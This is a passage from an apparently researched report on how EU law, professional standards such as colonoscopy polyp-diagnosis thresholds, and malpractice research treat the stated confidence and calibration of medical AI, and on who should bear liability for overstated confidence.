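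If the program displays a probability, its calibration error is the natural equivalent of the thermometer's limit. A manufacturer could state, for example, that its displayed probabilities were within five percentage points of the observed rates in each risk group. The MDR does not specify this measure, and a manufacturer could argue that sensitivity and specificity are enough.

### The timetable in December 2026

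The AI Act's duties for medical devices were due to start in August 2027. In July 2026, the EU adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The package postponed the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Another law firm, Cobalt, explains that the standards, assessment systems and official guidelines that companies need were still under development.

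The European Parliament had wanted to go further, and on 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products, so Articles 13 to 15 would no longer have bound the makers of medical AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep devices under both laws, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Parliament accepted the compromise on 16 June in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The omnibus did move machinery to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes.

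The omnibus may still lighten the duties on device makers. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which high-risk duties it will limit because a product law in Section A gives equal or better protection. Device makers could argue that the MDR's rule on limits of accuracy already covers part of Article 15. This would be harder to argue for automation bias, which the MDR does not mention.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would again move medical devices to Section B. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support a single framework for medical AI. The Commission would gain powers to set AI requirements within device law, and some governments want to add to these powers. A specialist at TÜV SÜD, a testing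 company, told RAPS that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into the MDR.

On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee approved its version. It largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, the Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027. It would then still have to agree on a text with the Council. If they finish before August 2028, Articles 13 to 15 may never apply directly to medical devices.

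Supporters of the move want to spare companies from proving the same thing under two laws, but doctors' and patients' groups are less willing to give up the AI Act. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) wants the Act to keep applying to devices, with more guidance for manufacturers. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against the Parliament's earlier attempt, warns that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk duties, and that copying the duties into device law would not solve this. After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members may have a commercial interest in more testing.

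The effect on clinicians would depend largely on what the Commission wrote into device law, and when. They would lose little if it copied Articles 13 to 15 on the day of the move. If it left the details for later, they would have only the MDR's general rules in the meantime, which were not written with automation bias in mind.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards will probably determine what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, standards are meant to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. Without such standards, each provider has to defend its own choice of metrics.

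The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a technical specification on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 25223. It could give developers shared methods and terms, but following an international specification does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an older assessment catalogue, suggests how a standard might treat the subject. It tells assessors to decide first whether an application needs to estimate its own uncertainty, and how good the estimate must be. It does not consider an estimate necessary in every field. It also notes that neural networks often report high confidence even when they are blatantly wrong, and that calibration can sometimes correct this afterwards. An assessor applying this approach to a diagnostic program would have good reason to demand an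 uncertainty estimate, because a confident error could lead to the wrong treatment.

### Whether the law requires confidence for each patient

The best textual argument that it does comes from Article 14, under which a doctor must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard it "in any particular situation". She can't correctly interpret a displayed 90% if such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help her decide when to disregard the output, because the figure is the same in every situation. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a list of risks from Articles 9 to 15, treats insufficient accuracy and output that people cannot interpret as separate risks. On that view, a provider can't deal with the second risk just by declaring an accuracy level.

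Article 9, on risk management, supports this reading. It requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, with information for users provided in addition. If a provider knows that its program displays 90% when the figure should be 70%, correcting the display may take little effort, so a warning in the manual would be a poor substitute. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, and calibration is an obvious candidate for a program that displays probabilities.

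The argument against a duty to state confidence for each patient is that lawmakers could easily have included one and did not. Articles 13 to 15 never mention calibration, uncertainty or a confidence score, although they cover details such as computing hardware and stop buttons. They place the declared accuracy in the instructions, which are the same for every patient. The duty to explain output applies only "where applicable", and the oversight measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate". *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) examines how uncertainty estimates can help providers comply with the high-risk requirements, but that does not make the estimates mandatory.

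The AI Act probably does not require a system to display a confidence figure for each patient. A provider could probably comply by showing a diagnosis without a number and declaring general accuracy figures in the manual. If the provider does display a probability, the Act gives regulators grounds to object when it is badly wrong, because a misleading number makes the output harder to interpret and creates a risk that the provider can reduce.

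Abstention falls between these two situations. No provision requires a system to withhold an answer when a patient is unlike those in its training data. But if a system like COMPOSER does withhold one, the people overseeing it arguably need to know, because they must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A blank screen that could mean either "low risk" or "indeterminate" would make that difficult.

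Under this reading, a provider could reduce its legal risk by removing the probability from the screen, which would leave the doctor with less information. A harmonised standard could remove this incentive by requiring diagnostic software to report calibration results and to warn clinicians when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Until a standard does so, a European hospital can ask for both when it buys a system. Once Article 13 applies, the hospital can also cite the provider's duty to supply the information needed to interpret the output.

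## Professional standards and malpractice

American and European laws on medical software rarely address how confident a system is about an individual patient. But since 2011, gastroenterologists have had a professional standard for when they may act on what they see through a colonoscope without laboratory confirmation, and it counts only diagnoses made with high confidence. Few gastroenterologists act without that confirmation, mostly because they fear being sued.

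### Polyps that doctors may leave or discard

Most polyps found during colonoscopy are 5 mm or smaller. Some are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, but many are harmless. About 1 in 11,000 polyps this small contains invasive cancer, according to *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps*. Doctors still remove nearly all of them and send them to a pathologist. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* puts the number removed at more than 2,000 for each cancer prevented.

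A doctor who could reliably identify polyps by eye could save much of this work. She could leave harmless ones in place in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last part of the bowel, and remove the others and discard them without analysis. *The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy PIVI* (Rex, Kahi and colleagues, 2011) set that society's thresholds for doing so. *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* (Houwen, Hassan and colleagues) set the European society's ten years later.

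| | Leaving a polyp in place | Removing and discarding it |
|---|---|---|
| American society | At least 90% of the polyps judged not to be adenomas are not | At least 90% agreement with pathology on when the patient should return |
| European society | At least 90% of precancerous polyps recognised, and 80% of harmless ones | At least 80% of each recognised |

All four thresholds apply only to high-confidence diagnoses. If the doctor is unsure, the polyp goes to the laboratory, so abstention is part of the standard. The American threshold for leaving polyps is close to a calibration requirement, because a confident diagnosis of "harmless" has to be right at least 90% of the time.

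The European panel based its figures partly on a simulation. If doctors recognised 90% of adenomas, which are precancerous, and 80% of the most common type of harmless polyp, then for every 1,000 patients with at least one tiny polyp they would leave 26 adenomas in place and avoid 324 needless removals. Of the 350 polyps left in place, 93% would be harmless, which also meets the American threshold. But this percentage depends on the mix of polyps. If half of a clinic's polyps were adenomas, a doctor who just met the European minimum would be right about only 89% of the polyps she judged harmless.

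Some doctors can meet the American thresholds. The *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015) pooled studies of doctors who used narrow-band imaging, which uses light that makes surface blood vessels stand out. When they judged a small polyp not to be an adenoma, they were right 91% of the time overall and 93% when they were highly confident. Most of the studies came from academic centres, and their results varied widely.

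### When an AI supplies the confidence

The European society wrote its standard for AI systems as well as doctors. But doctors judge for themselves when their confidence is high, whereas somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an AI's score counts as high confidence. *Advances in artificial intelligence and computer science for computer-aided diagnosis* found that developers used different cut-offs, with none agreed, and that most trials did not report high-confidence results separately.

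A developer could therefore meet the thresholds by raising the confidence cut-off. Suppose an AI calls 100 polyps harmless and is correct on 85 of them, including 19 of the 20 it scores highest. If the cut-off admits only those 20, the AI is 95% accurate on them and meets the American threshold for leaving polyps in place. The other 80 go to the laboratory, so the system is safe but saves little work. The thresholds set no minimum share of high-confidence diagnoses, so a hospital comparing two systems would need to know that share as well as the accuracy.

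One widely studied system, GI Genius, shows its confidence without a number. As the doctor moves the camera around a polyp, the screen shows "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or, when neither diagnosis has a majority among the recent video frames, "no-prediction". *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* presents this display as a deliberate way to let doctors see the AI's confidence, since a label that stays the same from every angle looks more certain than one that flickers.

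*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested how doctors used this display. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed 504 polyps from videos, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Correct AI advice raised their odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 3.48, and wrong advice lowered them by a factor of 1.85. A doctor with a 70% chance of diagnosing a polyp correctly alone would have about an 89% chance with correct advice and about a 56% chance with wrong advice. The doctors relied on the AI more when they were unsure and it seemed confident, and the doctors and AI together did better than either did alone.

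This is a better result than the radiologists had with CheXpert's probabilities. But every doctor saw the same display, so the experiment can't show that the confidence signal was the reason. The doctors may have recognised some of the AI's mistakes from the polyps themselves. The research team included a member of the AI group at Cosmo, the company that developed GI Genius.

Results from clinics are more modest. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a meta-analysis of 11 studies and 7,400 tiny polyps in which AI assistance did not increase the share of diagnoses that doctors made with high confidence. It reduced wrong diagnoses by about 12%, though the certainty of evidence was low. In *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, a study of 1,827 tiny polyps in routine practice, doctors recognised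 about as many adenomas without AI as with it. The doctors had often chosen whether to use it, so the two groups of polyps may have differed.

Better AI might not change practice much. *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* reports that doctors in the United States and Europe hardly ever discard polyps without analysis, even at academic centres that exceed the thresholds. The main reason is fear that a patient who later develops cancer will blame a discarded polyp. The American society's document does little to ease this fear, since Rex and colleagues state that it should not be read as "establishing a legal standard of care".

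### What medical bodies ask of AI and its users

Other medical bodies are less specific than the endoscopy societies. They mostly ask for information about an AI tool's general limits, and few of their demands are binding.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, has the most direct power over them, because a doctor can lose her registration for a serious breach of its standards. It applies its general standards to the use of AI. The 2024 edition of *Good Medical Practice* says doctors must "recognise and work within the limits of" their competence. The council's guidance on consent says the information doctors must give patients will usually include "uncertainties about the diagnosis or prognosis". A doctor who adopts a program's diagnosis therefore usually has to explain how uncertain it is, which is difficult if the program doesn't report that uncertainty.

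The American Medical Association (AMA) cannot impose duties on developers, so it lobbies for laws that would. In November 2026 it called for legislation requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data and to carry adequate liability insurance (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA is particularly concerned about plausible recommendations that are based on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses and that a physician may be unable to verify.

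The World Health Organization, which advises governments and developers, asks in its 2021 guidance on AI ethics for accurate information about the "assumptions and limitations of the technology". In its 2024 guidance on general-purpose models that handle text and images, it warns that these models can encourage automation bias, in which clinicians overlook errors they would otherwise have caught.

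In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that hospitals train staff in each tool's uses and limits, monitor its performance and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission could later make such advice a condition of accreditation, which hospitals have strong financial reasons to keep.

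None of these provisions requires a tool to show a calibrated probability for each patient. The endoscopy societies could be more exact because they addressed a single decision with two possible errors, which they could count and compare.

### TRIPOD+AI and the reporting of calibration

Hospitals can ask about calibration only if someone has measured it. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for research papers on clinical prediction models, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. Researchers following it should specify how they evaluated the model, for example by its calibration, discrimination or clinical usefulness. They should also report the results with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients, and describe any recalibration.

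Under other items, which concern the model's use, researchers should state whether the model produces a probability or a category, explain how they chose any cut-off, and describe what users should do when input data are poor or missing. To follow the checklist, a paper on a polyp AI would have to explain the AI's cut-off for high confidence.

TRIPOD+AI sets standards for how researchers report a model, not for how good the model is, so they can follow it perfectly while reporting that their model is badly calibrated. Many journals ask authors to use such checklists, but a company that sells a model without publishing a study faces no such pressure. The checklist also suits a sepsis score better than a chatbot's free-text answers, for which researchers have written a separate extension.

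### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with an AI

In malpractice cases, courts usually consider whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Few courts have applied that test to a doctor who used AI, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November 2026 Axios story, drew on their results.

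Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

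In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI found it. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI found the cancer.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that without this information people assume AI gets everything right. Another possible reason is that the radiologist's miss seems more excusable if a system that rarely misses bleeds missed the same one. If so, a higher error rate might help the radiologist less.

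A radiologist can also reduce the apparent blame by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, by members of the same team, describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a version of the brain-bleed case where the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the AI, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after. The second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

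Research on treatment decisions suggests a smaller penalty. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told participants about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German physicians as participants, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

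| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in every group, but they had departed from both normal practice and the AI's advice. The last two rows are more informative because a doctor who rejected unusual advice gave the patient standard care, traditionally a doctor's best defence. Participants still did not consider her more reasonable than one who followed the AI.

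Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept an AI's advice would grow as AI became more common. In the American surveys, the penalty for rejecting standard advice instead fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The two samples came from different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

All these participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case before they decide. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although the likely verdict influences the settlement. The invented patients were always harmed, and in the radiology cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the AI was always right. That is realistic for a lawsuit, because a patient whose doctor was right to overrule a false alarm has no reason to sue. But the percentages therefore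 measure how people judge a doctor after a bad outcome, not her chance of losing a lawsuit each time she disagrees with an AI.

### Relying on an AI for legal protection

Fear of liability can make a doctor follow an AI even when its stated confidence doesn't justify doing so. Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed, and the radiologist, after reading the scan herself, correctly puts the chance at 7%. If missing a bleed does nine times as much harm as a needless follow-up scan, she should order the follow-up only if the chance of a bleed is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. But if she fears a lawsuit for overruling the AI, and so treats a missed bleed as 19 times as harmful as a needless scan, her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, and she orders the scan.

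For 1,000 such patients, the extra scans would cause 930 units of harm, compared with 630 from the 70 missed bleeds. Better calibration wouldn't prevent the extra scans, because the radiologist already knows the right probability. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI, because if they overrule it and are wrong, that will be held against them. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

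With polyps, the same fear makes doctors rely on AI too little. When an AI confidently labels a polyp "non-adenoma", the patient could avoid having it removed, but the doctor sends it to the laboratory anyway. The choice that leads to another test seems to carry less legal risk, so doctors can end up trusting an AI's alarms too much and its reassurances too little.

### Stated confidence as evidence in court

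Some hospitals already keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If the archive also stored the AI's confidence, lawyers on either side of a malpractice case could use it.

A low confidence figure could protect a radiologist who overruled the AI. Jurors who learn only that the AI "found" a bleed may think she ignored a clear warning. They may be more forgiving if the record shows that the AI put the chance of a bleed at 7%, and that she had read the scan first and noted why she disagreed. This is plausible because participants gave more lenient verdicts after learning an error rate, but the radiology studies did not test a confidence figure for the individual case.

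The same record could count against her if the figure was low but still above the treatment threshold. At the AI's estimate of 15%, a bleed was unlikely, but a follow-up scan was worthwhile because a missed bleed does so much harm. The patient's lawyer could reasonably ask why she didn't order one.

A doctor who followed the AI could also be more exposed to a malpractice claim if it had reported low confidence. Suppose it cleared a scan but marked the result as uncertain, and she signed the report without looking further. She could not argue that nothing had suggested a problem, because the record would show that she had a warning and did nothing about it. This gives doctors a sensible incentive to check uncertain results, provided the mark appears only on doubtful cases. A developer that puts it on every result shifts blame to the doctor, as a general disclaimer does.

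The figure deserves weight in court only if it is well calibrated. If the AI displays a 7% chance of a bleed, but 20% of scans given that figure turn out to show one, the 7% is a poor defence. A hospital can't know whether it has this problem unless it has compared the displayed figures with what the scans turned out to show.

### Whether developers should bear more of the liability

Doctors and hospitals currently carry most of the liability risk in the United States. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers are still liable in most states when an AI tool contributes to harm. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case about a patient's death after screening for heart abnormalities, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.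 Some contracts also make the customer cover the vendor's losses. The AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets such clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. When a tool overstates its confidence, that is usually the developer. If a program displays 90% for diagnoses that are right 70% of the time, a doctor who uses it a few times a week may never notice. The developer could find the error by comparing past results with outcomes, and correct it for every customer at once. A licence that leaves the decision to the doctor doesn't help her if she relied on a wrong number. Compulsory insurance would put more pressure on developers to fix such errors, because an insurer would want to see calibration results before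 setting a price.

There are good arguments against moving liability from doctors to developers. A developer does not examine the patient or control how a hospital uses its software, and a model that was well calibrated when sold can become inaccurate as the hospital's patients change. Doctors with broad legal protection would have less reason to check an AI's advice. The AMA's proposal limits this danger by protecting only physicians who use a tool as intended, but the AMA has an interest in moving liability away from its members. Developers who feared lawsuits might hide their models' probabilities or make the models abstain too often or understate confidence, and patients could lose a useful tool.

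Radiologists disagree about legal responsibility when an AI contributes to harm. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected radiologists to take responsibility, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. There are signs of a shift towards shared responsibility. Anderson told Newsweek that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance.

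A rule aimed at overstated confidence would answer some of the objections. The developer would declare how closely the tool's stated probabilities match outcomes, and for which patients, and would be liable for harm if they were less accurate than declared. The hospital would be liable for using the tool on other patients, and the doctor for ignoring a clear warning. Courts would still have trouble with single cases, because one patient turning out not to have the disease doesn't prove that a 90% estimate was wrong. A claimant would need the results from many similar patients, which usually only the hospital or the developer has.
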